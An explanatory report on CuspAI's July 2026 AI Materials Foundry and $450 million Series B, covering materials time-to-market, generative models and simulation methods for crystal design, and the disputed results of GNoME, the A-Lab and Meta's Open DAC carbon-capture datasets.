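# CuspAI's AI Materials Foundry and its $450 million funding round (July 2026)

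## What was announced, and the background needed to follow it

CuspAI, a company in Cambridge, England, uses artificial intelligence to design new materials. Chad Edwards, a chemist who had worked in quantum computing, and Max Welling, a professor of machine learning, founded it in 2024. On 20 July 2026 CuspAI launched the AI Materials Foundry, a network of more than 45 companies, laboratories and data owners. Nvidia, the chip designer, provides computing power, and Meta's research laboratory provides a model that simulates atoms. The same day CuspAI confirmed that it had raised $450 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion. According to Reuters' *UK government, Bezos back CuspAI's $450 million round*, the venture capital firms Kleiner Perkins and NEA led the round, and the new investors included Jeff Bezos's investment fund and the British government's Sovereign AI fund.

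Edwards and Welling argue that the next 50 years of industrial progress depend on materials that do not yet exist. Most of the time it takes to bring a new material to market is spent on work that follows the first idea, which affects how much software can help.

### What a material is to an engineer

Engineers describe a material by its composition and its structure. Composition is which elements the material contains and in what proportions. Structure is how its atoms are arranged and how larger features, such as grains and pores, fit together. Composition and structure together largely determine the material's properties, such as its strength, melting point, electrical conductivity and how long it lasts in salt water. For example, diamond and graphite are both pure carbon, but diamond is hard and transparent while graphite is soft and black, only because their atoms are arranged differently.

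A buyer also wants to know what a material costs per tonne and whether a factory can make it consistently. CuspAI's launch release, which the trade site North American Clean Energy carried as *CuspAI Launches ‘AI Materials Foundry’ a Global Network to Accelerate Breakthrough Discoveries*, gives examples of both physical and commercial requirements a customer might set. One is a semiconductor with a particular band gap (the energy an electron needs before it can carry current), and another is a polymer that costs less than a set amount.

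### From idea to product

In outline, researchers propose a structure, compute how it should behave, make a little of it in a laboratory (synthesise it), test it, and then work out how to make it in bulk. CuspAI's *Join the materials discovery revolution* lists almost the same steps: define, generate, simulate, synthesise, scale. In practice, researchers go back to the start when a test fails, often many times.

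The time all this takes is usually measured in the four stages set out in *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each stage has a defined end. For *Economic Analysis of National Needs for Technology Infrastructure* (2018), Scott, Walsh and colleagues asked 121 experts, nearly all of them in industry, how long each stage lasts, what a year of it costs and how many projects get through it. The table gives the experts' average answers, with the yearly cost of the design stage set at 1.

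| Stage | The stage ends when | Years | Relative cost per year | Projects that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design (or discovery) | Researchers have promising compositions, tried at bench scale | 2.6 | 1 | 29% |
| Development | One composition, and a way of making it, is ready for production scale | 3.0 | 3.9 | 48% |
| Manufacturing | The production process and the resulting product are final | 2.0 | 16.5 | 72% |
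| Deployment | The first commercial product uses the material | 2.5 | 11.9 | n/a |

The total is about ten years (10.2 in the study). The three percentages multiply to about 10%, so roughly ten projects begin for every material that reaches a product. These figures are experts' estimates, not measurements from company records, and they vary a good deal by industry. The total is 5 years for chemicals and 12.5 for computers and electronics, both with wide margins of error.

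The design stage takes about a quarter of the time and about 19% of the money spent per successful material, even when failed projects are counted. Software that made design instantaneous but changed nothing else would still leave a wait of seven and a half years. Reducing failures may bring a bigger gain. The same experts told Scott and colleagues that better data, models and shared tools could cut the number of projects started per success from 9.8 to 5, and the total time to 6.6 years. A design tool that picks better starting points would save money in the later stages, where a failure costs far more.

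Two of CuspAI's investors apply to discovery a span that, in the 2018 estimates, covers everything up to the first commercial use. Josh Coyne of Kleiner Perkins (Coyne (2026), in *CuspAI*) wrote that materials discovery has traditionally taken more than ten years of trial and error, and Sovereign AI (2026) wrote of "years or even decades" of experimentation. Drexel University Libraries' *Materials Genome Initiative* (2015) gives a longer figure of 20 years or more, but it counts from the initial discovery to the market, after the search has ended.

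The lithium-ion battery shows how long materials development can take. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2019* (2019), Stanley Whittingham began the work during the oil crisis of the 1970s. He found that titanium disulphide has spaces between its atoms that can hold lithium ions, and used it as the cathode (the positive electrode) of a battery that gave just over two volts. But the other electrode contained metallic lithium, which is so reactive that the battery could explode. In 1980 John Goodenough showed that a cathode of cobalt oxide could give as much as four volts. Akira Yoshino replaced the metallic lithium with petroleum coke, a carbon material, and in 1985 had a battery that was safe enough to sell. It reached the market in 1991, eleven years after Goodenough's cathode and six after Yoshino's working design.

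Some materials are developed much faster. King (2019), in *Faster*, cites one that was discovered in 1984 and entered commercial production in 1986. Computation has already shortened some of the slow cases. Scott and colleagues describe a steel that the company QuesTek designed with computer models for the landing hooks of US Navy aircraft. It took nine years to get from the start of design to flight-qualified parts, compared with the ten to twenty years typical for parts on which a flight depends.

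### Working backwards, and what the computing costs

In inverse design, the user states the properties they want, and the software works back to structures that may have them. A chemist working forwards would instead pick a substance and find out what it does. Coyne compares CuspAI's system to a search engine. This is a fair description of how people use it, but slightly misleading about the results, because a web search returns pages that already exist. A generative model (an AI model that learns the patterns in known examples and produces new ones) can return a structure that no laboratory could make. Coyne acknowledges that earlier AI systems often did this, and says CuspAI's system also simulates whether a material can be made.

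Someone therefore has to check the proposals, and laboratory work is too slow and expensive to check more than a few. The standard way to check them by computer is density functional theory, or DFT. How atoms hold together depends on their electrons, but the exact quantum mechanical equations for electrons are impractical to solve for more than a few particles. DFT makes the problem manageable by working with the overall density of electrons at each point in space instead of following every electron separately. It calculates the energy of a given arrangement of atoms. A lower energy than the alternatives suggests that a structure will hold together, and the way the energy changes as atoms shift gives the forces on them.

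DFT is still slow, especially for large structures. In its standard form, the computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so a structure with twice as many atoms takes about eight times as long.

A machine-learned potential is a neural network that predicts energies and forces directly from the positions of the atoms. Researchers train it on DFT results for a very large number of structures, after which it can make predictions without solving for the electrons. Its computing time rises only in proportion to the number of atoms. *UMA* (2025) introduced the family of potentials that Meta contributes to the Foundry, with training data covering about half a billion structures.

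A rough comparison shows what that is worth. Suppose, purely for illustration, that DFT needs ten minutes for one calculation on 100 atoms. With cubic growth, 10,000 atoms would take a million times as long, or 19 years. The speed tests in *Optimizing Cross-Domain Transfer for Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2025) included a simulation of 10,000 silicon atoms on one Nvidia H100 chip. The potential got through 0.36 nanoseconds of simulated time a day in steps of a millionth of a nanosecond, which works out at about a quarter of a second per step. (The fastest potential in the comparison ran at about twice that speed.)

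Even with that enormous saving, simulation has hard limits. At 0.36 nanoseconds a day, a year of computing covers about 130 nanoseconds in the life of the material, which is far too short to show a battery electrode aging. The search space can also be too large to simulate in full. CuspAI puts it at 300 trillion structures in one of its projects. At a hundredth of a second each, one chip would need about 95,000 years to go through them, so a search on that scale must rule out most of the structures using methods that need less computation.

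Speed is also a poor guide to usefulness. *UniFFBench* (2025), which compares machine-learned potentials with laboratory measurements, found that their raw speeds differed only fourfold, from about 0.7 to 2.8 seconds per step. The difference grew to more than 53-fold after accounting for how many simulations ran to completion. And since a potential is trained on DFT calculations, it generally reproduces DFT's errors for a given class of materials.

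### Candidate, sample, product

A computed candidate is a file listing a material's atoms and their positions, with its predicted properties attached. The prediction may be excellent even if nobody has ever made the material.

A synthesised sample is a physical piece of the material, perhaps less than a gram, that somebody has made and can measure. Making one from a predicted structure can fail in many ways. There may be no practical chemical route to the structure, the ingredients may settle into a different one, or the material may form as predicted and then fall apart in damp air.

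A qualified product is material from a real production process that has passed the tests its users require. Getting there from a sample is the expensive part. According to Scott and colleagues, a pilot batch of a new alloy can require melting 1,500 pounds of metal, and production batches run to several tons. Medical implants and aircraft parts need formal certification, and sometimes the material needs its own certification before it can be used in a part. Consistency also becomes a problem at this scale, because no factory controls composition perfectly. Scott and colleagues compare choosing a material to choosing a hilltop. A slightly lower summit with gentle slopes can be better than the highest peak with a cliff beside it, because a small manufacturing error then reduces performance only slightly. A search that ranks candidates only by their best predicted performance will tend to miss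 this advantage.

Simulation can also help here. Scott and colleagues think its main value is generally in avoiding failed tests, and that a material must still pass about as many tests as it would without simulation.

The field's vocabulary blurs these distinctions. In the NIST framework, "candidate" compositions come at the end of the design stage, by which time researchers may well have made and measured small pieces. CuspAI's launch release says its project with the Finnish chemicals company Kemira produced "twenty validated novel candidates for further testing and validation", while Coyne calls the same twenty "candidate designs". "Validated" might mean that a second, more careful calculation agreed with the first, or that a chemist made the material and measured it. Press coverage of the launch differed on what remained to be proven. TNW's *A British AI lab signed up Nvidia, Meta and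 Samsung* said the Foundry still had to prove that its models can find materials that hold up in a real laboratory, which is the step from candidate to sample. eWeek's *CuspAI Raises $450M as AI Materials Discovery Enters Its Validation Phase* focused on the next step, whether anyone can manufacture the Kemira materials economically and get them to perform at industrial scale.

### How the funding works

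A young company that cannot yet cover its costs from sales raises money by selling newly created shares, usually in a series of rounds. These usually get larger as the company grows, starting with a small seed round, followed by a Series A, a Series B and so on. The July 2026 round was CuspAI's Series B. Its Series A had raised $100 million, according to *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI’s US$450 Million Series B* (2026) by Latham & Watkins, the law firm that acted for the two lead investors. A lead investor negotiates the price and terms with the company and usually invests one of the largest amounts. The other investors mostly accept those terms, so their participation does not mean that they examined the technology independently.

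The Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*贝索斯与英国政府4.5亿投资CuspAI AI材料研发* (2026)) describes CuspAI's $2.6 billion valuation as post-money, meaning that it includes the new investment. Reuters and Latham & Watkins give the figure without specifying. If it is post-money, the investors valued the existing company at $2.15 billion, and their $450 million bought about 17% of the company. If the figure excludes the new investment, they bought about 15%.

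Either way, the valuation is the price of a new share multiplied by the total number of shares, many of which were not sold in the round. It measures what a small group of investors would pay for a claim on future profits, so a company can reach a high valuation without a qualified product. But Scott and colleagues report that startups built around a single new material struggle to raise capital, because development can take more than ten years and venture funds typically aim to return their investors' money in about ten.

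## 2024: the founding of CuspAI and the method it was built on

Chad Edwards, CuspAI's chief executive, grew up in rural Wales and was the first in his family to go to university, where he studied chemistry. He worked at the chemicals company BASF and in Google's quantum computing group, then became the first commercial employee of Cambridge Quantum, which wrote software for quantum computers. Sovereign AI credits him with helping the company grow from 14 employees to more than 550 before it merged with a Honeywell business to form Quantinuum. According to *Material Revolution* (2026), a profile by CuspAI investor Northzone, he noticed that customers in very different industries all lacked the new materials they needed. Generative AI could by then produce prose, images and code from prompts, and Edwards wondered why it could not do the same for materials.

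He took the idea to Max Welling, who was leaving Microsoft Research and had been thinking about something similar. Welling trained as a physicist, doing his doctorate under the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. He then worked, as Kleiner Perkins notes, as a postdoctoral researcher under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He later became a professor of machine learning in Amsterdam and a vice president at Qualcomm and then at Microsoft. In a February 2026 interview, Latent Space's *Searching the Space of All Possible Materials*, he said he had started the company because of climate change. He estimated that keeping warming within two degrees will require removing carbon dioxide from the air for 50 to 100 years, at about half the rate people now emit it, and said nobody yet knows how to do that.

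Edwards and Welling founded CuspAI in March 2024, according to Tsai in *CuspAI bags US$30 million, taps AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*, and announced it on 18 June with $30 million in seed funding and Hinton as an adviser. Quoted in *CuspAI raises $30M to create a GenAI-driven search engine for new materials* (2024), Edwards argued for inverse design by asking, "why can't you put properties in and get materials and molecules?" Welling gave an example in CuspAI's 18 June release. A user could ask for a material that selectively binds carbon dioxide under specified conditions, and the software would generate, evaluate and improve possible structures. Laboratory tests would then show whether chemists could make the material and whether it was stable.

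These were the goals of a three-month-old company, and neither founder explained how the software would generate a structure. The best public guide to the method is Welling's earlier research and other groups' work on the same problem.

### The variational autoencoder

Welling is best known for the variational autoencoder, or VAE, an early type of generative model. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced it at the University of Amsterdam. (Diederik Kingma went on to co-found OpenAI and later invested in CuspAI.)

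A VAE consists of two neural networks. The encoder compresses an example x, such as an image, into a short list of numbers z, known as its code. The decoder tries to rebuild x from z. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean and a spread instead of a single exact value. Training adjusts both networks to make this quantity as large as possible:

L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

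The first term measures reconstruction and is high when the decoder rebuilds the example x well. q(z|x) is the range of codes that the encoder gives for x, and p(x|z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original x when given the code z. E means the average over codes drawn from q(z|x).

The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are identical. The distribution p(z) is a standard bell curve centred on zero. For one number in the code, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). It is zero when the mean is 0 and the deviation is 1. It rises to 2 if only the mean changes, to 2, and to about 1.8 if only the deviation changes, to 0.1. The penalty therefore discourages the encoder from placing codes far from the centre and from making them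 too exact.

That penalty makes a VAE useful for generating new examples. Because the codes overlap in one region, a program can draw a random z from the bell curve, and the decoder will usually turn it into something that resembles the training data. Without the penalty, the encoder could scatter its codes widely, and most random draws would fall into gaps that the decoder wasn't trained on.

L is also a lower bound on log p(x), which measures how probable the whole model makes the example. Computing log p(x) directly is usually impractical, so training raises the bound instead. Because the code is drawn at random, the obvious way to estimate how a change to the encoder would affect the result is too noisy to use. Kingma and Welling solved this by writing the draw as z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise from outside the network. The encoder's outputs μ and σ then enter through ordinary arithmetic,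 so training can adjust them in the usual way.

The method is not specific to chemistry, but it suits materials because the codes are continuous. Software can adjust a code gradually to improve a predicted property, then decode the result. Newer systems often combine VAEs with other techniques. The review *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) describes Chemeleon, a crystal generator that pairs a VAE's codes with a diffusion model.

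### Equivariance

The Foundry release carried by North American Clean Energy also credits Welling with co-inventing equivariant neural networks. (Welling told Latent Space that Taco Cohen, with whom he did the work, was its main driver.) A function f is equivariant under a transformation g if

f(gx) = g f(x)

In words, transforming the input and then applying f gives the same result as applying f and then transforming the output. For example, let x be the positions of the atoms in a molecule, g a rotation, and f the calculation of the forces on the atoms. If the force on one atom points east and someone turns the molecule a quarter turn anticlockwise, the force must then point north, with the same strength. Turning the molecule does not change its energy, so for energy the rule is f(gx) = f(x), a special case called invariance.

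An ordinary neural network has to learn these facts from examples of the same molecule in many orientations. An equivariant network has them built in through constraints on its weights, so whatever it learns in one orientation holds in every other. It therefore needs less training data, which helps when each example requires a DFT calculation. But Welling told Latent Space that training an ordinary network on rotated copies, though it never captures the symmetry exactly, sometimes works better because equivariance constraints can make good weights harder to find.

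### How a diffusion model generates a crystal

A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged examples. The best-documented one for crystals is MatterGen, from Microsoft Research. Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2023) described it in *MatterGen* three months before CuspAI was founded. A fuller version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in January 2025 as *A generative model for inorganic materials design*. Welling had helped to lead Microsoft's work on AI for science but is not an author of either version.

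MatterGen represents a crystal by its unit cell, the block of atoms that repeats throughout the material. It describes the cell by the element of each atom, the atoms' positions, and the lattice (the size and shape of the cell).

1. A program takes a known crystal and damages it in small steps. It hides the identity of each atom behind a blank marker. It shifts the atoms at random until every position is equally likely, and an atom that leaves through one side of the cell comes back in through the opposite side. It also distorts the lattice towards randomly varied shapes that average out to a cube of typical density.
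2. A neural network sees crystals at every stage of damage and learns to predict the repair. MatterGen's network trained on 607,683 crystals with up to 20 atoms in the cell. It is equivariant for positions and lattice, so it does not have to learn the symmetries from data.
3. To add a target property, researchers insert small extra modules into each layer of the network and continue training on crystals for which they know the property. This needs far fewer examples. For bulk modulus, which measures how strongly a material resists compression, 5,000 were enough.
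4. During this further training, the program sometimes replaces the property value with a blank. The same network thus learns to make repairs both with and without a target.
5. To generate a crystal, the program starts from random noise and a requested value, say a bulk modulus of 200 gigapascals (GPa). At each step it computes both repairs and exaggerates the difference between them.

The last step follows a simple formula:

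guided repair = blank repair + γ × (targeted repair − blank repair)

With γ at 1, the program would use the targeted repair as is. *CrystalREPA* (2026) reused MatterGen's procedure and its original setting of 2, so each step goes twice as far toward the target. After many steps, the noise becomes a complete crystal structure. Guidance makes the requested value more likely but does not guarantee it.

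### What CuspAI has disclosed

CuspAI has confirmed the general approach but not which type of generative model it uses. Welling told Latent Space that the platform has "a generative component that you have to train", followed by increasingly compute-intensive simulations and then experiments. *Startup aiming to build AI models for chemistry adds two AI 'godfathers'* (Kahn, March 2025) reported that CuspAI was using an ensemble of models that each optimised a different aspect of a material. The 2026 Foundry release mentions only "generative models", and TWIML AI's *Why the Next AI Breakthrough May Come from Physics with Max Welling* (2026) lists foundation models for chemistry, agents, simulation and automated experiments.

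The claim that CuspAI uses VAEs or diffusion models is therefore an inference from its staff's research. The evidence for diffusion is stronger. Welling has written a book on the mathematics that diffusion models share with thermodynamics. Aron Walsh, who became CuspAI's chief scientific officer in December 2025, had already helped develop a diffusion model that generates crystals from text, according to *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* (2025). This is close to Edwards's original idea, although the text described the crystal's composition and symmetry class rather than the properties a customer would want.

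The evidence for equivariance is firmer, at least in simulation. CuspAI's open-source simulation toolkit, kUPS, can run NequIP, an equivariant machine-learned potential, but CuspAI may use something else for its own searches.

The choice of generator may matter less than it seems. Welling told Latent Space that the platform's design is "not rocket science" and that the company's advantage lies in its data and the hard work of building the system.

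### GNoME and the A-Lab

By the time CuspAI launched, Google DeepMind had used a system called GNoME to produce a very large catalogue of predicted crystals. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) explains that GNoME made candidates by swapping elements in known crystals or arranging atoms at random, rather than by working backwards from desired properties. A neural network then predicted which candidates would be stable, DFT calculations checked the most promising, and the results went back into the training data. Over six rounds, the share of checked structures that proved stable rose from under 6% to over 80%.

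Here, a compound is called stable if its atoms could not reach a lower energy by separating into other compounds. Researchers call the set of stable compounds the convex hull. GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with earlier databases. When the new structures were also compared with one another, 381,000 remained on the updated hull.

Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that the method can find real materials. This number is not a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. Merchant and colleagues also rechecked the simpler compounds with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of those with two or three elements remained stable. They warned that later discoveries could push some of their crystals off the hull, just as GNoME had displaced at least 5,000 earlier ones.

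Kahn reports that some chemists questioned the usefulness of GNoME and a separate Microsoft search for battery materials because the proposed candidates, even if stable, would be too difficult or expensive to mass-produce. In the same article, CuspAI responded that it was trying to develop a model of how easily a chemical company could manufacture a given material.

A companion project at Berkeley, the A-Lab, tested whether robots could make predicted compounds. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how software trained on published syntheses proposed up to five recipes for each target. Robots mixed the powders, heated them and examined the products by X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. When no recipe gave a yield above 50%, another algorithm suggested different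 ingredients.

The original claim was 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Critics questioned whether the X-ray patterns identified the compounds and whether the compounds were new. Part of the difficulty is disorder: a computed structure gives every atom a fixed place, but in a real sample two similar elements may share the same positions at random. The supposedly new compound may then be a variation on a known one.

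*Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* (2025) compared 43 A-Lab crystals, including partial successes, with the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a curated collection of measured structures. It found a close geometric match for every one, and two were already in the database with the same composition. A close match weakens a claim of novelty but does not prove that two materials are the same. For example, the A-Lab compound Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈ closely matches the known ZnCr₂O₄ but has iron in place of a quarter of the chromium.

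The A-Lab's team replied formally in January 2026 in *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), writing that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which they had mistakenly included in the training data, and reanalysed the other 40 reported successes by hand. They confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, so the corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%. *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, a review from February 2026, repeats the old figures. Kristin Persson, a co-author of the A-Lab paper, has advised CuspAI since March 2025.

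The corrected study still shows how hard it is to make a predicted material. Only 30% of the 353 recipes produced their target. All the targets were predicted to be on or very near the hull, and among them Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear link between computed stability and success in the laboratory. Slow reactions accounted for 11 of the 17 outright failures, and the team rescued two targets by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to higher temperatures.

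### MatterGen's results, and later work

MatterGen came closer to what Edwards had described, because users could specify a property they wanted the material to have. Of 1,024 structures generated without a target, 75% were within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the hull, Zeni and colleagues' threshold for stability, but only 3% were below the existing hull. The A-Lab had chosen targets within 0.01 electronvolts per atom of the hull.

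Asking MatterGen for a specific property did help. In one test, the researchers looked for new structures with a bulk modulus above 400 GPa, not far below diamond's, using at most 180 DFT property calculations. MatterGen found 106, compared with 40 from screening existing candidates, even though the labelled training data contained only two such structures. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 106 may be alloys of the same elements in different proportions.

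The laboratory test was much smaller. The team generated 8,192 structures for each of four target values, filtered them down to 75, and chose four to make. One synthesis succeeded, producing TaCr₂O₆, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its atoms were disordered, unlike those in the generated structure.

Zeni and colleagues report that the material's bulk modulus was within 20% of the 200 GPa target. They estimated it from another measure of stiffness and a computed ratio rather than measuring it directly. The 20% figure also relies on the highest of four measurements, which gave 169 GPa. They considered this the best estimate because the powder sample was probably not fully compact. The average was 158 GPa, or 21% below the target. One success in four attempts shows that the approach can work, but four attempts are far too few to estimate how often it does.

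MatterGen also regenerated more than 2,000 experimentally verified structures from the ICSD that were not in its training data, which is indirect evidence that at least some of its output can be made.

Much of the later work has gone into steering the generators. *Generative Models for Crystalline Materials* describes ways to guide a finished model towards a property without retraining it. *Property-Guided Diffusion for Inverse Design of Crystalline Materials* (2026) adds property modules to another crystal generator, DiffCrysGen, and retrains the whole network with them, again using comparatively little labelled data. Better steering should leave fewer poor candidates to filter out, but these models still don't show how to make the structures they generate. In April 2026, *Generative design of inorganic materials* still described the success of generative models as "varying".

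CuspAI's first project was also beyond what MatterGen could do. The company wanted porous materials that absorb carbon dioxide. The leading kinds include metal-organic frameworks, or MOFs, which are crystals of metal atoms joined by carbon-based links. Zeni and colleagues list MOFs among the possible future extensions of their model. MatterGen's training crystals had at most 20 atoms in the unit cell, while the MOF that CuspAI later used to test the speed of kUPS has 114.

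## 2024 to May 2026: searches for materials to capture carbon and remove PFAS

CuspAI has disclosed the most about two searches for metal-organic frameworks (MOFs), one to capture carbon dioxide from the air and the other to remove PFAS (long-lasting fluorinated "forever chemicals") from water. Chemists made and tested some of the materials from the first search, with disappointing results. The published results of the second search are computed designs.

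### Why MOFs suit both tasks

In both tasks, a material must capture a scarce molecule from among far more plentiful ones. Outdoor air contains about 420 molecules of carbon dioxide per million, and usually far more water vapour. The US limits for PFAS in drinking water, announced in 2024, are in parts per trillion, and one part per trillion is a gram in a million tonnes of water. The material therefore needs a large internal surface that holds the target more strongly than it holds anything else.

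MOFs can offer both. Their links and metal atoms (often in small clusters) form an open scaffold. MIL-101(Cr), a much-studied MOF made with chromium, has about 3,300 square metres of surface per gram (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, *Benchmarking CO2 Adsorbents for Direct Air Capture with an Amine-Grafted Metal–Organic Framework*, 2026). Chemists can swap the metal, lengthen the links to widen the pores, or attach groups to the pore walls that attract a particular molecule. To capture carbon dioxide, Zhang and colleagues filled the pores of MIL-101(Cr) with an amine, a nitrogen compound that reacts with the gas. In earlier experiments cited in *High-Throughput Computational Exploration of MOFs for Short-Chain PFAS Removal* (2026), versions of the same MOF took up PFOA, a common PFAS, from water.

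The best MOF also depends on where it will be used. Al Majalla's *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* points out that one suited to a humid site at sea level will differ from one suited to dry mountain air.

A molecule can stick to a pore wall by weak physical attraction (physisorption) or by a chemical reaction (chemisorption). Stronger binding captures more of a scarce gas, but releasing the gas generally takes more energy. The amine-filled MOF captures carbon dioxide well and releases it easily. At 400 parts per million, it took up 3.12 millimoles of carbon dioxide per gram, or about 137 milligrams, and it released the gas at only 50°C. In a stream of gas, it captured 12.4% of its own weight in carbon dioxide when the gas was dry and 9.7% at 50% relative humidity. However, Zhang and colleagues call it a model for studying the chemistry, not an industrial material, because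 chromium-based MOFs are hard to scale up.

### How software computes uptake

Adsorption is the sticking of molecules to a surface. The basic measurement is the adsorption isotherm, which Ran, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *RASPA3*, define as the relation, at a constant temperature, between the amount adsorbed and the pressure or concentration outside. The usual way to compute one is grand-canonical Monte Carlo simulation. The program starts with a block of the porous material, treats it as if it were in contact with an endless supply of gas, and proposes random changes. It may shift a gas molecule, turn it, insert a new one or delete one. It then accepts or rejects each change with a calculated probability. For an insertion, *Performance-based screening of porous materials for carbon capture* (2020) gives this rule:

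P(N → N + 1) = min{1, [βfV / (N + 1)] × exp(−βΔU)}

- N is the number of gas molecules already in the block, and V is the block's volume.
- f is the fugacity, which is the pressure of the gas corrected for the way real gases depart from ideal behaviour. For carbon dioxide in outdoor air, it is close to 40 pascals.
- β is 1/(k_B T), where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.
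- ΔU is the change in potential energy caused by the insertion. It is negative where the pore attracts the molecule, and enormously positive where the molecule would overlap an atom.
- "min" caps the probability at 1.

The product βfV is the number of molecules the same volume would hold if it contained only ordinary gas. Dividing by N + 1 balances insertions with deletions, because the program could later remove any of the N + 1 identical molecules.

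For an empty cube of MOF three nanometres wide, at 25°C and in contact with outdoor air, βfV is about 0.00026. Where the pore neither attracts nor repels carbon dioxide, the program accepts only about one in 3,800 insertions. It accepts 11% if the pore attracts the molecule by 15 kilojoules per mole, and all of them at 25 kilojoules per mole. The rule for deletions inverts the fraction, and ΔU becomes the energy needed to remove the molecule. The program would accept about 16% of attempts to remove a molecule held by 25 kilojoules per mole.

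After many moves, the average number of molecules stabilizes. That average is one point on the isotherm, and runs at other pressures give the rest. CuspAI's documentation for its kUPS toolkit contains the same rule in logarithmic form.

The exponential makes the answer very sensitive to ΔU. An error of 0.1 electronvolts per molecule (about 10 kilojoules per mole) changes the exponential term by a factor of about 50 at room temperature. ΔU comes from a force field, a set of formulas or a trained neural network that gives the energy of any arrangement of atoms. *Performance-based screening of porous materials for carbon capture* treats the force field as the main input and nearly everything else as technical detail.

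The basic method also holds the MOF's atoms still, although some frameworks flex when a guest molecule enters. Simulations with water can get stuck because water molecules cling together in clusters. Large, flexible molecules need special insertion techniques, since a whole one placed in a pore at random will nearly always hit something. A search for PFAS filters has to deal with both water and large, flexible molecules.

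### The dataset made with Meta and Georgia Tech

CuspAI also helped to improve the energies calculated for carbon dioxide. *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks* (Sriram, Brabson and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly 60 million DFT calculations on about 15,000 MOFs, covering carbon dioxide, water, nitrogen and oxygen. The team came mainly from Meta, the Georgia Institute of Technology and CuspAI, and Max Welling was a co-author. In most of the calculations, the researchers used a classical force field to place gas molecules in a MOF's pores, then used DFT to let all the atoms, including those of the framework, move to a lower-energy arrangement. They used the results to train machine-learned potentials for screening other MOFs.

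The dataset replaced one that Meta and Georgia Tech had released without CuspAI. *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery* (Sriram, Choi and colleagues, 2023) reported 38 million calculations on 8,400 MOFs, covering only carbon dioxide and water, and identified many promising materials. The later team found two errors in the earlier dataset's energies.

The smaller one was numerical. DFT calculations on crystals sample the electrons' behaviour at a grid of points, and the 2023 team had used a single point for every MOF, which is too coarse when the unit cell is small. In a check of 100 systems, about 7% of the calculations were off by more than 0.2 electronvolts. The error stayed nearly constant while the atoms settled, so the researchers recalculated only the first and last steps of each run and used the average of those two corrections for the steps between. This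 took less than 1% of the computation a full rerun would have needed.

The other error made gases appear to stick too well. The adsorption energy is a difference:

adsorption energy = energy of MOF with gas − energy of empty MOF − energy of gas alone

A gas molecule can shift a MOF into a lower-energy arrangement, which the MOF keeps after the gas is removed. The 2023 calculations used the empty MOF's original, higher energy, so they counted energy released by this rearrangement as part of the adsorption energy. For the new dataset, Sriram and colleagues removed the gas, let each MOF relax again, and used the lowest energy they found for the empty MOF. This weakened the median adsorption energy by more than 0.1 electronvolts, enough to change a ranking completely.

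By then the 2023 results had drawn public criticism. The original team had listed 135 MOFs, out of 5,961 without deliberate defects, that bound carbon dioxide by more than 50 kilojoules per mole and held it more tightly than water. Jin, Garcia and Smit (2025), in *Correspondence on “The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery”*, recalculated the binding energies and found only one MOF that met those criteria, which was not among the 135. They did not recheck the whole dataset, because they left out some kinds of structure to save computing time. They blamed the empty-framework error and errors in the source structures. An automatic checker flagged about 40% of the source structures as electrically charged, often because hydrogen atoms were missing or an earlier clean-up had deleted charged solvent molecules, so that the files no longer described the materials chemists had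 made.

Smit told the Financial Times, "I wish they had computed a bit less and thought a bit more," in the article *Meta's AI climate tool raised false hope of CO₂ removal, scientists say*. A.J. Medford of Georgia Tech, who worked on both datasets, replied that the team had not set out "to conclusively identify new materials". Meta said it had called the materials only promising and worth closer inspection.

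The 2025 team ran a version of the same checker but kept the flagged structures, reasoning that its DFT calculations had treated every one as electrically neutral. Keeping them is defensible for training a potential, since the network still learns about forces from calculations on unrealistic structures. Jin and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to choose what to make, because a chemist can't make a framework that exists only because of a clerical error. Users can choose the full dataset or a filtered one.

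The team's own tests give some support for using cleaner data. Two copies of one potential, trained on the full and filtered sets, predicted adsorption energies almost equally well, with average errors of 0.077 and 0.080 electronvolts respectively. On a separate set of 59 MOFs chosen to test flexing, the filtered version had an R² of 0.54 and the full version −1.26, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Both did poorly at identifying which frameworks would deform significantly.

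*LitMOF* (2025), an outside study with a similar conclusion, used AI agents to correct MOF structures against the original literature. The corrections reduced the number of candidates that bound carbon dioxide strongly enough to capture it from air from 1,945 to 1,446, so about a quarter of the apparent candidates came from errors in the files.

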